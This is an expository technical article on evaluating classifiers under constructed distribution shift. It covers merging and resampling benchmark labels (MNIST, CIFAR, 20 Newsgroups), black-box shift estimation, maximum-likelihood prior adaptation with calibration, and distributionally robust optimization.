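# Testing classifiers under distribution shift by regrouping benchmark labels

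## What regrouping labels does to a benchmark

Classification is the task of assigning each example, such as an image or an email, to one of a fixed list of classes. A researcher fits a classifier to some of the examples whose classes are known and measures its error, the fraction of the remaining examples it gets wrong. Most researchers split the examples into training and test sets at random, so every kind of example is about as common in one set as in the other. Storkey and Sugiyama (2007), in *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift*, remarked that so close a match is probably rare once a model goes into use.

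Distribution shift is a difference between the source, the distribution the training data come from, and the target, the distribution the test data come from. One simple kind is a change in the class prior, the share of all examples that belongs to a class. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a medical example. In a case-control study, researchers recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease, so half the people in the source are ill. Among the patients a doctor sees later, the share may be far smaller, and nobody knows it beforehand. A classifier trained on the study will diagnose the disease too often if it still assumes that half of the patients are ill.

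Ideally, a researcher would test a classifier under distribution shift using labelled data from both distributions. A recorded shift is a difference between data collected in different places, at different times or from different populations. Such data are often hard to get, and the researcher can't choose how large the shift is. Researchers therefore commonly use a constructed shift, made by rearranging a single dataset. The existing class labels make this easy. A researcher can change how often each label occurs, or merge several labels into one broader class and use the old labels to record what that class contains.

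### The datasets and their merged versions

Much of this work uses a few old and well-known collections. MNIST has 70,000 images of handwritten digits in ten classes. 20 Newsgroups is a set of messages from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. UCI KDD Archive's *20 Newsgroups* (1999) describes it as 1,000 articles from each of twenty groups, with about 4% of the articles posted to more than one group. The first part of a group's name gives its top-level topic. Five groups fall under "comp" (computing), four each under "rec", "sci" and "talk", and one each under "alt", "misc" and "soc". Two tables, satimage and letter, come from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) repository. Satimage has 4,435 rows of satellite measurements in six classes of ground, and letter has 20,000 rows describing printed capitals in twenty-six classes.

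In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) merged the classes of all four benchmarks. They turned MNIST into a choice between odd and even digits and 20 Newsgroups into a choice among seven topics. For satimage and letter, they sorted the classes by size and assigned them alternately to a positive and a negative class. A merged class, such as "odd digit", is a coarse class, and the original classes within it are its subcategories. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with influenza, where types A, B and C are subcategories of a "flu" label. Three of the seven newsgroup topics contain only one group each, so the mix of subcategories within them cannot be changed.

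Merging also changes how hard the problem is. Hu and colleagues (2018) trained linear models by empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary method of minimizing the average loss on the training data, where the loss is a penalty for poor predictions. The error was 10.0% on the ten MNIST digits and 13.3% when they were merged into odd and even. Merging raised the error on satimage from 25.2% to 36.4% but lowered it on 20 Newsgroups from 28.9% to 19.0%. Two opposing effects are probably involved. Once 3 and 5 share a class, mistaking one for the other no longer counts as an error. Similarly, newsgroups about computing resemble one another enough that many of the original mistakes may have been between groups on the same topic. But a linear model has only one flat boundary with which to separate two classes, and all the odd digits have to end up on the same side of it. The error on the merged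 task is therefore not a reliable estimate of the error on the original one, even before any shift.

### The latent-category model

Storkey and Sugiyama supplied the model behind most of these constructions. Each example belongs to a category $z$, which the classifier need not see (hence "latent"). Nature first draws $z$ with probability $p(z)$, then draws the example itself, with features $x$ and class $y$, from the distribution $p(x,y|z)$ that belongs to the category. In the target, the categories have new probabilities $q(z)$, but each category produces examples exactly as before:

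$$q(x,y|z) = p(x,y|z), \qquad q(z) \neq p(z).$$

The equality on the left is the fixed-conditional assumption, which says that the data within each class or subcategory have the same distribution in source and target. On MNIST, the target may contain more 2s than the source, but the 2s in both sets come from the same distribution. This assumption can fail in real-world data, for example when the people writing the digits change. It holds by construction when a researcher draws the 2s for both sets at random from the same pool.

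Storkey and Sugiyama wrote about regression, the prediction of a number, and tried their method on a UCI dataset of cars. They trained a model to predict fuel consumption on cars from one place of origin and tested it on cars from two others. Hu and colleagues later applied the same assumption to classification.

When $z$ is the class itself, $p(x|y)$ stays fixed and only $p(y)$ changes. This is class-prior shift, also called label shift, the older case that Saerens and colleagues treated. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends this assumption for diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. If an epidemic makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms, $p(y)$ changes but $p(x|y)$ stays the same.

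Hu and colleagues leave the choice of categories to the user, who should know something about the changes to expect. They suggest class labels or subcategories, or else the time and place of collection. The choice determines which shifts the model allows. If all the data form one category, it allows none. If every example is its own category, any reweighting of the data fits the model, so the assumption rules out almost nothing. Storkey and Sugiyama claimed that latent categories can arguably cover most situations of shift, which is true partly because one can always divide the categories further. A test on ten digits covers changes in the mix of those digits, but not a change in the share of 7s with a crossbar, unless somebody has labelled the crossbars.

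### Three things a researcher can do with the labels

With the model in place, the constructions come down to three operations:

- Resample the classes. The researcher keeps the original labels and draws more examples from some classes than from others. The result is a class-prior shift.
- Merge classes and change the subcategory shares. The classifier learns only the coarse classes, while the researcher uses the old labels to alter the mix. This produces a subcategory shift, in which the shares of the subcategories change, so the make-up of a coarse class can change too.
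- Merge classes and keep some subcategories out of training. A classifier might learn "odd" from 1, 3, 5 and 7 and then meet 9s in the test. This is unseen-subcategory shift: for at least one category, $p(z)=0$ but $q(z)>0$.

Withholding a subcategory from training is a harder test for a classifier than changing the proportions of subcategories. Hu and colleagues' theory doesn't cover it, because they consider only cases where everything in the target also occurs in the source. Storkey and Sugiyama allow for categories that occur only in the target, and in their car test the training data included no cars from the target's places of origin.

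Whether a given change is a class-prior shift or a subcategory shift depends on the task. Take a source in which each MNIST digit makes up 10% of the images, and a target with many more 1s:

| Share | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 1, among all images | 10% | 30% |
| Each of 3, 5, 7 and 9, among all images | 10% | 5% |
| Each even digit, among all images | 10% | 10% |
| All odd digits, among all images | 50% | 50% |
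| Digit 1, among odd digits only | 20% | 60% |

For a classifier that names the digit, this is a class-prior shift. Five of the ten class priors have moved, and each class looks as it did before. For a classifier that says "odd" or "even", the class priors have not moved at all. What has changed is the make-up of the odd class, which is a mixture of its digits:

$$p(x|\text{odd}) = \sum_{z\ \text{odd}} p(z|\text{odd})\, p(x|z).$$

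Every $p(x|z)$ on the right is fixed, but the weights multiplying them have changed, so the typical odd digit looks different. The fixed-conditional assumption therefore fails for the class "odd", even though it holds for each digit.

When the new class priors are known, Saerens and colleagues correct a classifier by multiplying its probability for each class by the ratio of the new prior to the old one, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. When the classes are the ten digits, this triples the weight on 1 and halves the weight on 3, 5, 7 and 9. When the classes are odd and even, both ratios are one, so the correction changes nothing even though the distribution of images has changed.

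The two descriptions agree for some mixes. If every odd digit rises to 16% and every even digit falls to 4%, the odd class grows from 50% to 80%, but each odd digit still makes up a fifth of it. This is a class-prior shift for both tasks, and the correction works at either level.

### The error under any mix

Now take a classifier that is already trained and does not change when it meets the target. Let $R_z$ be its error on category $z$, that is, the fraction of examples from that category that it gets wrong. Its error on the target is the chance of drawing each category times the chance of a mistake within it, added up:

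$$R_q = \sum_z q(z)\, R_z.$$

The target error is the average error over draws from $q(x,y|z)$, weighted by $q(z)$. By the fixed-conditional assumption, $q(x,y|z)$ equals $p(x,y|z)$, so the average error within each category is the $R_z$ that the researcher can measure on held-out source data. The formula applies to both resampled classes and remixed subcategories.

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 10% of the images of each of eight digits and 30% of the images of each of the other two. If all ten digits are equally common, its error is $0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 14\%$. If the two hard digits make up half of the target data, the error is $0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 30\% = 20\%$. In general, the error is 10% plus 20 percentage points times the share of the hard digits, so it stays between 10% and 30% for any mix of digits.

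For a fixed classifier, the list of per-category errors already contains every result that such a test can give. A researcher who has the ten numbers can calculate the expected error for any mix of digits, including the worst mix within some limit, which is the score Hu and colleagues use. Drawing fifty resampled test sets and running the classifier on each adds sampling noise but no information. The 20% error in the example comes from counting the two digits with 30% error more often, so it is not new evidence about how the classifier copes with change.

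The list of errors is specific to one classifier and one task. If the researcher resamples the training data and retrains, the new classifier will make new errors. The task also determines what counts as an error. Mistaking a 3 for a 5 is an error in ten-digit classification but not in odd/even classification, since both digits are odd.

The list must also be fine enough. With two classes and no subcategories, the formula is a standard part of ROC analysis, which charts a two-class classifier by the fraction of positives it catches (the true positive rate, tpr) and the fraction of negatives it wrongly flags (the false positive rate, fpr). Flach (2007), in *UAI'07 tutorial on ROC analysis*, writes accuracy as pos × tpr + neg × (1 − fpr), where pos and neg are the class priors. An analyst who knows both rates can use this to predict accuracy at any class prior. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On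 the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned against relying on such predictions when the classes contain causally relevant subclasses whose frequencies may change at different rates.

Suppose the hard digits are 3 and 5, and the task is to tell odd digits from even ones. When all ten digits have equal shares, the error is 18% on the odd class and 10% on the even class. In the target, 3 and 5 together make up half of the images and the other eight digits split the rest evenly, so 68.75% of the images are odd digits. An analyst who has only the two class errors would predict an error of $0.6875 \times 18\% + 0.3125 \times 10\% = 15.5\%$, but the true figure is still 20%. The prediction is 4.5 percentage points too low because the 18% is an average over equal shares of the odd digits, and 3 and 5 make up a larger share of the odd digits in the target.

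In *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, Fawcett and Flach (2005) divided applications into two general types. They argued that Webb and Ting's worry applies mainly to one type, and that there are real applications of the other type in which the true and false positive rates can be expected to stay the same. The disagreement is over how often class priors change in practice without a change in the makeup of each class. A constructed shift can't settle this, because the researcher determines whether that makeup changes by choosing which shares to move.

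Keeping a subcategory out of training causes a different problem. The sum still holds, but one of the $R_z$ can't be measured on the source, which has no examples of that subcategory. If the classifier was trained without 9s, for example, its error on 9s can be measured only by testing on the target.

Some methods adapt a trained classifier to the target, such as the procedure Saerens and colleagues published in 2002. It averages the classifier's probabilities over a batch of unlabelled target examples to estimate the new class priors, uses that estimate to correct the probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. They tested it on Ringnorm, an artificial dataset with two classes. They trained a neural network on 500 examples of each class, then tested it on sets of 1,000 in which the share of the first class ranged from 10% to 90%. At a share of 10%, accuracy was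 90.1% without adaptation and 93.6% with it, although the procedure estimated the share at 14.7%. Correcting with the true share raised accuracy to 94.0%. At 50%, where there was no shift, adapting made little difference (87.0% before, 86.9% after).

The untouched network is a fixed classifier, so by the formula its accuracy should follow a straight line as the share grows, apart from sampling noise. The published figures depart from this line, at 90.4%, 87.0% and 90.0% for shares of 40%, 50% and 60%. Accuracy on a single test set of 1,000 has a standard error of about one point, and Saerens and colleagues repeated the whole design ten times, so the three-point dip is hard to attribute to chance. Its cause is unclear, but it is at least a reason to be careful with gains of a point or less in the same experiment.

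An adapted network's performance need not change linearly with the class mix. Each target mix yields different corrected probabilities, and so in effect a different classifier with its own per-class errors. The original network's errors do not determine how well the procedure will estimate a new prior from a finite batch, or how much a bad estimate will hurt performance. Testing such methods at several mixes can therefore reveal effects that those errors do not show.

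## Changing the proportions of the classes

Testing a method that adapts to new class priors requires target sets with known priors, preferably many of them. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, described three ways to make such sets from an ordinary benchmark, and later experiments have largely used the same ones. Lipton and colleagues first split the data into training, validation and test pools, then choose the class shares for the source and the target and draw examples from each pool to match. They draw at random within each class, so the fixed-conditional assumption holds.

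### Four sampling recipes

Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, added a fourth method, the minority-class shift. The examples below assume ten classes that start out equal in size.

- Knock-out shift: delete a fraction $\delta$ of one class. If $\delta = 0.5$, that class falls from 10% of the data to 5.3%, and each of the others rises to 10.5%.
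- Tweak-one shift: give one class a share $\rho$ and divide the remainder equally. If $\rho = 0.9$, each of the other nine classes gets 1.1%.
- Minority-class shift: give several classes the same small share and divide the remainder equally. Five classes at 1% leave 19% for each of the other five.
- Dirichlet shift: draw all the shares at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of positive numbers that add up to one.

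For a Dirichlet shift, the researcher sets a single number, $\alpha$. One way to make the draw is to take a random number for each class from a gamma distribution with shape $\alpha$, then divide each number by their total. The average share is 10% whatever the value of $\alpha$, but a smaller $\alpha$ spreads the shares further apart. With $k$ classes, the variance of each share is

$$\frac{k-1}{k^2(k\alpha+1)}.$$

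For ten classes, this and the related formulas for the Dirichlet distribution give:

| | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a class's share | 21 points | 9 points | 3 points |
| Average number of classes with a share below 1% | 6.2 | 0.9 | almost 0 |
| Chance that one class has more than half the data | 77% | 2% | almost 0 |

At $\alpha = 0.1$, one or two classes usually make up most of the data and several are nearly absent. At $\alpha = 1$, the largest class averages 29% of the data and the smallest 1%. At $\alpha = 10$, most classes stay between 7% and 13%, which is a mild shift. Two draws with the same $\alpha$ can differ a lot, so researchers average results over many draws.

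It also matters whether the researcher shifts the source or the target. A lopsided target makes the task easier, as Azizzadenesheli and colleagues point out. If one of ten classes makes up 90% of the target, a classifier that always predicts that class is 90% accurate, though it gets every example of the other nine wrong. For this reason they also report the macro-averaged F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each class and then gives all classes equal weight. A lopsided source with a balanced target makes the task harder, because the classifier learns some classes from very few examples, and those classes are as common in the target as the rest. Accuracy can therefore rise as the shift becomes more severe when the target is lopsided, and fall when the source is.

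### Black-box shift estimation

Lipton and colleagues developed black-box shift estimation to estimate the target's class shares from unlabelled examples, using only the outputs of any existing classifier. The method starts from the confusion matrix $C$, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the fraction of all source examples that belong to class $j$ and that the classifier assigns to class $i$. The researcher measures $C$ on labelled source data that the classifier did not train on. Let $\mu_i$ be the fraction of target examples that the classifier assigns to class $i$, which requires no labels to measure. Let $w_j = q(y=j)/p(y=j)$ be the unknown ratio of the target share of class $j$ to its source share.

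Under class-prior shift, the classifier makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in source and target. If a class is twice as common in the target, all the predictions that come from it, right and wrong, are twice as common too. Adding up over the classes gives

$$\mu_i = \sum_j C_{ij}\,w_j, \qquad\text{or}\qquad Cw = \mu.$$

Take the case-control study again, with half the people ill. Suppose the classifier flags 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. In a target group of unlabelled patients it flags 17%. The equations are

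$$\begin{pmatrix}0.40 & 0.05\\ 0.10 & 0.45\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_{\text{ill}}\\ w_{\text{healthy}}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.17\\ 0.83\end{pmatrix},$$

and the solution is $w_{\text{ill}} = 0.2$ and $w_{\text{healthy}} = 1.8$. The ill make up $0.2 \times 50\% = 10\%$ of the target. Simply counting the flags would have given 17%, because more than half of the flagged patients are healthy.

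Lipton and colleagues then retrain the classifier on the source data, multiplying the loss on each example by the $w$ of its class. Chance can make an estimated ratio negative. If the classifier had flagged only 8% of the target group, fewer than expected from false alarms alone, the estimated number of ill patients would have been negative. A negative weight would reward the classifier for mistakes, so Lipton and colleagues replace it with zero.

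Besides the fixed-conditional assumption, the method requires that every class in the target also occur in the source and that $C$ be invertible, which means that the classifier's outputs must distinguish the classes. The classifier can otherwise be biased or inaccurate, but a weak one makes the estimate less precise. In the example, the estimated share of ill patients is the flagged fraction minus 10%, divided by the gap of 0.7 between the two flagging rates. With 1,000 target patients and exact knowledge of the rates, its standard error is about 1.7 percentage points. If the classifier instead flagged 55% of the ill and 45% of the healthy, the divisor would be 0.1 and the standard error would be about 16 points.

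The error bound that Lipton and colleagues proved expresses the same dependence. With $n$ labelled source examples, $m$ unlabelled target examples and $k$ classes, with high probability

$$\|\hat w - w\|^2 \le \frac{c}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\log n}{n}+\frac{k\log m}{m}\right),$$

where $\hat w$ is the estimate and $c$ a constant. The number $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how close $C$ is to being uninvertible. It is zero if the classifier cannot tell some classes apart at all, and equals the smallest class prior if the classifier is perfect. The term $\|w\|^2$ grows with the severity of the shift. Lipton and colleagues conclude that a researcher who can choose which examples to label, and knows nothing about the target, should build a source with equal class shares.

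With few examples, the measured $C$ may be almost uninvertible by chance, which can make the estimates very inaccurate. The method of Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, regularized learning under label shifts, therefore estimates the departure from no shift, $\theta = w - 1$, with a penalty on its size that pulls uncertain estimates towards zero. It then uses the weights $1 + \lambda\hat\theta$, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 (ignore the estimate) and 1 (apply it in full).

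### Maximum-likelihood adaptation

The iterative procedure of Saerens and colleagues uses the classifier's probabilities instead of a confusion matrix. Starting from the source priors $p(i)$, it replaces the current estimate $q(i)$ of each target prior by

$$q_{\text{new}}(i)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{x}\frac{\frac{q(i)}{p(i)}\,p(i|x)}{\sum_j \frac{q(j)}{p(j)}\,p(j|x)},$$

where the outer sum runs over the $m$ target examples. Each term is the classifier's probability for class $i$, corrected for the current estimate of the priors.

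In the medical example, 89% of the people flagged in the source are ill, as are 18% of those not flagged. If the classifier reports exactly these two probabilities, the estimated share of ill patients in the target falls from 50% to 30%, 20% and 16% in the first three rounds, and eventually settles at 10%, which matches the result of black-box shift estimation. The procedure is a case of expectation–maximization, a general algorithm for finding the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, proved that the likelihood is concave in the class shares, so the procedure can't get stuck at a local maximum lower than the global one.

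The procedure does depend on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies, so that about 80% of the examples to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 for a class belong to that class. Modern neural networks are often overconfident. If the medical classifier made the same decisions but reported 99% for flagged patients and 2% for the rest, the procedure would settle at about 16.5% ill instead of 10%. It would treat nearly every flag as certain, so the estimate would be close to the raw count.

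Researchers usually correct calibration using held-out source data. Temperature scaling divides all of a network's raw scores by one number before turning them into probabilities. This reduces overconfidence, but Alexandari and colleagues found that it can leave the average probability of a class far from its true share. They added a separate offset for each class and called the result bias-corrected temperature scaling.

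Alexandari and colleagues also changed the meaning of $p(i)$ in the formula. Saerens and colleagues used the share of class $i$ among the source labels, whereas Alexandari and colleagues used the classifier's average probability for class $i$ on held-out source data. Only the average probability guarantees that the procedure detects no shift when the target is identical to the source. On photographs of retinas, with temperature scaling, adaptation lowered accuracy by more than 60 points when it used label shares and raised it by about two points when it used average probabilities. With bias-corrected scaling, both choices gave the same result.

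### The MNIST and CIFAR experiments

All the results in this part date from 2018 to 2020. They come mainly from MNIST and CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes of equal size, such as cats and trucks. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with a hundred classes.

Lipton and colleagues first tested whether they could detect a shift. They divided MNIST's training images into three sets of 20,000, removed some of the images of the digit 5, and trained a small neural network for five passes through the data. They then used a standard statistical test to compare the network's outputs on validation and test images. Without a shift, the test raised false alarms at the intended rate. With half of the 5s removed, it detected the shift more often than a test that compared the images directly. With 80% removed, the test detected the shift much less often when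 the network had been trained for one pass instead of five, as expected if detection depends on the classifier's quality.

To test estimation, they kept the MNIST source balanced and drew the target's class proportions from Dirichlet distributions with $\alpha$ = 0.1, 1 and 10. They compared black-box estimation with kernel mean matching, which reweights the source classes until the distribution of images resembles the target's. The computation for kernel mean matching grows with the cube of the sample size, so they could run it on at most about 8,000 examples. The error of black-box estimation fell faster than that of kernel mean matching as the sample grew. On CIFAR-10 they varied the share of one class from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and drew 20 targets for each of several Dirichlet settings. They report that the correction improved prediction, but it can do worse than the baseline on very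 small datasets because it sets aside half of the labelled data for estimating $w$.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues examined that weakness. They divided each dataset into two equal pools, one for the source and one for the target, and sampled 20 datasets for each setting. With large target samples and large shifts, their weight estimates had about a tenth of the baseline's error, and accuracy was up to 20% higher. In one MNIST experiment, the source had only 1,000 images, with about ten (1%) for each of five digits. Ignoring the estimated weights worked best with fewer than about ten target images, a partial correction worked best with between 10 and 500, and the full correction worked best with more than 1,000. With a poorer initial classifier, more target images were needed before the full correction was worth using. An unweighted classifier sometimes beat both their method and that of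 Lipton and colleagues, which a comparison of only the two corrections would not show.

Neither group compared its method with maximum-likelihood adaptation on calibrated probabilities. Alexandari and colleagues made that comparison using ten CIFAR-10 networks and ten random trials per network. Each trial used 8,000 validation and 8,000 test images. The table gives the median squared error in the estimated ratios $w$, averaged over the ten classes and multiplied by 10,000.

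| Method | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, uncalibrated | 79.5 | 14.7 | 6.0 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature scaling | 69.3 | 14.8 | 5.8 |
| Maximum likelihood, bias-corrected scaling | 2.2 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Black-box estimation, uncalibrated probabilities | 9.2 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Regularized estimation, uncalibrated probabilities | 9.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 |

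Under the severe shift, maximum likelihood has the largest error of the three methods when used without calibration and the smallest when used with bias correction. Under the mild shift, the three methods have similar errors. An experiment that used only $\alpha = 10$ would have missed most of the effect of calibration.

How much a larger sample helps depends on the method. When the sample size grew from 2,000 to 8,000 at $\alpha = 0.1$, the error of black-box estimation fell from 30.9 to 9.2 on the table's scale, not far from the fourfold drop that theory predicts. The error of uncalibrated maximum likelihood fell only from 104.9 to 79.5, because most of it is bias, which more data does not remove.

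The absolute errors are small, however. CIFAR-10's source classes each have a share of 10%, so a squared error of 79.5 in the table means an error of roughly 0.9 percentage points in a typical class share. The accuracy gains were correspondingly similar with and without calibration, and they depended much more on the severity of the shift. At $\alpha = 0.1$, adaptation raised accuracy by 5.3 points without calibration and 5.8 with bias correction. At $\alpha = 10$, the gains were 0.25 and 0.84 points. When one class made up 90% of the target, they were 15.9 and 17.4 points.

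On CIFAR-100, bias correction again reduced the error under the severe shift, from 1.72 to 0.12 (unscaled, with 10,000 examples). At $\alpha = 10$, however, regularized estimation did slightly better than maximum likelihood when both used bias-corrected probabilities, with errors of 0.073 and 0.088. The accuracy gains with bias correction were 24.3 points at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 21.1 points at $\alpha = 10$, where a typical class share moves only from 1% to between 0.7% and 1.3%. Correcting for such a small change should not improve accuracy by 21 points, so something other than the class priors probably contributes to these gains.

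Alexandari and colleagues also resampled a dataset of retinal photographs graded from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe disease). They changed the healthy share from 73% to 50% or 90% and kept the relative proportions of the four disease grades fixed. At 50%, with 1,500 validation images, adaptation raised accuracy by 2.2 points without calibration and 4.6 with bias correction. Although the photographs come from real patients, the shift is constructed. In a real clinic, the mix of disease grades could well change along with the share of healthy patients.

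Accuracy figures from the three groups are not directly comparable, because Lipton and colleagues retrain the classifier with the estimated weights, as do Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, whereas Alexandari and colleagues only adjust its probabilities. They therefore compare maximum likelihood with the other methods only on the error in $w$.

### Repeated test images

MNIST has 10,000 test images, about 1,000 for each digit. Suppose a researcher wants a target of 8,000 images in which one digit makes up 60%. That takes 4,800 images of the digit, so the researcher has to draw with replacement. On average, the draws contain about 992 different images, each appearing about five times.

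The repeats make the sample look more informative than it is. If the classifier gets 5% of this digit wrong, the usual formula for 4,800 independent images gives a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. But chance enters twice, first in which 1,000 images are in the test pool and then in how often the researcher draws each one. More draws reduce only the latter. The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ satisfies

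$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{eff}}} \approx \frac{1}{1000}+\frac{1}{4800},$$

which gives about 830 images and a standard error of 0.76 points. Scoring each of the 1,000 images once would have been slightly more precise.

This affects published experiments. Alexandari and colleagues used MNIST test sets of 8,000 in which one digit made up 90%, which means 7,200 draws from about 1,000 images. As the samples grew from 2,000 to 8,000, the error of black-box estimation from uncalibrated probabilities fell from 66.2 to 29.8 on the earlier table's scale, a factor of 2.2. With independent images, it should fall by a factor of about four. Repeated images may be part of the reason for the difference, because extra draws from an unusual pool cannot correct for what is unusual about it.

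Even a hundred repetitions of the whole experiment cannot show how much the results would vary with different test images if every trial draws from the same pool. The trials differ in their random class shares, draws and networks, so a significance test across them assesses only how reliably one method beats another on these images.

Drawing without replacement, as Azizzadenesheli and colleagues did in one CIFAR-10 experiment, avoids repeated images but limits either the shift or the size of the test set. For example, if one digit makes up 90% of an MNIST test set without repeats, the set can contain only about 1,100 images. A fixed classifier needs no resampling, because its error on any mix of classes can be calculated from its error on each class. For adaptive methods, researchers should report the number of different images as well as the number of draws.

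### Later methods

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift*, let the class proportions drift while the classifier is in use, as the proportion of patients with flu does over a year. Their method updates the class weights after each unlabelled example, using the same confusion-matrix equations. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with simulated drift and on research papers whose mix of subject categories changed over years of submissions. In both tests, their methods matched or beat the best single set of weights chosen with hindsight. The result on research papers is encouraging because that shift was recorded rather than constructed, although good accuracy there doesn't show that the papers within each category stayed the same.

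In *ELSA*, Tian, Zhang and Zhao (2023) tried to avoid the calibration step. Their method estimates the weights by solving linear equations, as black-box estimation does, but matches more informative functions of the data between source and target. They report lower errors than the uncalibrated methods and results competitive with calibrated maximum likelihood, with less computation.

More recent theory covers targets that contain a few examples from outside the model. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, considers a target in which a fraction $\lambda_0$ of the examples comes from some arbitrary other distribution, such as corrupted images. When the classifier's probabilities are exactly right for the source, the total error in the class shares, summed over the classes, satisfies

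$$\|\hat\beta-\beta^*\|_1^2 \le \frac{1}{K}\left(\lambda_0+\frac{k\log(n/k)+\xi}{n}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-\xi}$. Here $\beta^*$ holds the true class shares among the uncontaminated examples, $\hat\beta$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, $n$ is now the number of target examples, and $K$ is a constant that depends on how distinct the classes are. The damage depends on how many foreign examples there are and not on what they look like. Lecestre also proves that a suitably calibrated classifier gives the same rate of convergence as a perfect one, though possibly with a worse constant. This supports the earlier experimental findings on calibration.

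The theorem describes how the error scales but is of little use for calculating it. One constant in the proof is 2.1 million, so with ten classes the bound guarantees nothing until the target has hundreds of millions of examples. The theorem also bounds the squared error, so a contamination of 1%, which adds 0.01 to the right-hand side before the division by $K$, can contribute as much as 0.1, or ten percentage points, to the total error if $K$ is one. Lecestre's paper includes no experiments.

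### When the classes themselves change

The constructed tests measure how well a method estimates class shares, and how much the estimates help, when the fixed-conditional assumption is true. They also measure how the error depends on sample size, severity and calibration. The tests can't show whether the assumption holds in any application, because the researcher built it into the data.

When the assumption fails, the estimate may be wrong but still look plausible. Suppose the classifier that flags 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy in the source is applied to a target group where half the patients are ill, as in the source. Many of these ill patients are at an earlier stage of the disease, so the classifier now catches only 60% of them. It flags 35% of the target group, which gives a black-box estimate that 36% are ill. This implies a large shift in the class priors, although they have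 not changed. Correcting for it would make the classifier less likely to diagnose the disease, when it is already missing more cases than before.

Lipton and colleagues recommend their correction as one of the first things to try, even when the assumption is doubtful. They also propose checking the assumption by reweighting the source examples by the estimated $w$ and testing whether their features then match the target's. The features must include more than the predicted class. In the medical example, the reweighted source matches the target's 35% of flags exactly, because the method calculates the weights to produce that match. Measurements that distinguish early from late disease could reveal the problem.

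Azizzadenesheli and colleagues are more cautious. Their error bound has an extra term when the data within the classes change, and this term is larger when the estimated weights are applied at full strength. They also write that their experiments allow no final conclusion about real-world data, which usually violate the assumption that the data within each class stay the same. For cases where symptoms depend on both the disease and living conditions, they suggest assuming only that patients with the same disease and living conditions have the same distribution of symptoms in source and target. Their method can then estimate a separate weight for each combination of disease and living conditions, if the living conditions have been recorded.

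## Changing the mix of subcategories inside merged classes

The adaptation methods described so far need unlabelled examples from the target. A researcher who has none can instead train a single classifier that should perform reasonably well across a range of possible targets. A common way to do this is distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the average loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set. In 2018, Hu and colleagues examined whether these classifiers are robust. They proved that a widely studied version of the method offers little benefit in classification, proposed another that reweights whole classes or subcategories, and tested both on the merged benchmarks.

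### Reweighting single examples

A target that contains nothing absent from the source is a reweighted source. The weight of an example is $r(x,y)=q(x,y)/p(x,y)$, so an example with a weight of 2 is twice as common in the target. An f-divergence measures how far the target is from the source by averaging a convex function $f$ of these weights:

$$D_f[q\|p]=\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[f(r(x,y))\big],\qquad f(1)=0.$$

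If every weight is 1, the divergence is zero. Hu and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where $f(r)=r\log r$, and the Pearson divergence, where $f(r)=(r-1)^2$. The version of robust training they criticized considers every target whose divergence from the source is at most $\delta$. Because it doesn't restrict the target in any other way, two images of the same digit can have very different weights, and the fixed-conditional assumption may not hold.

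Their first theorem concerns the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is simply the error. To make the error as high as possible, the weights must shift from examples the classifier gets right to examples it gets wrong. Because $f$ is convex, nothing is gained by treating one wrong answer differently from another. One weight for all the right answers and one for all the wrong answers are enough, and the worst-case error then depends on the classifier only through its ordinary error $R$. With the KL divergence, it is the largest $q$ that satisfies

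$$q\log\frac{q}{R}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-R}\le\delta.$$

For $\delta=0.5$, an ordinary error of 10% corresponds to a worst-case error of about 50%, 14% to 57% and 20% to 66%. The worst-case error rises with the ordinary error until it reaches 100%, at an ordinary error of about 61%. Below that point, the two measures rank classifiers in the same order, so a researcher would choose the same model settings with either one.

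The 0-1 loss is hard to optimize, so researchers train with a surrogate such as cross-entropy, which penalizes mistakes more when the model is more confident. Hu and colleagues proved two further results for common surrogates. First, if the model can represent any function and the source distribution is fully known, robust training can still lead to the decisions that minimize ordinary error on the source. Second, for two-class models of any kind, any solution robust training converges to is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. The steeper loss puts more emphasis on the worst-fitting examples, which makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers.

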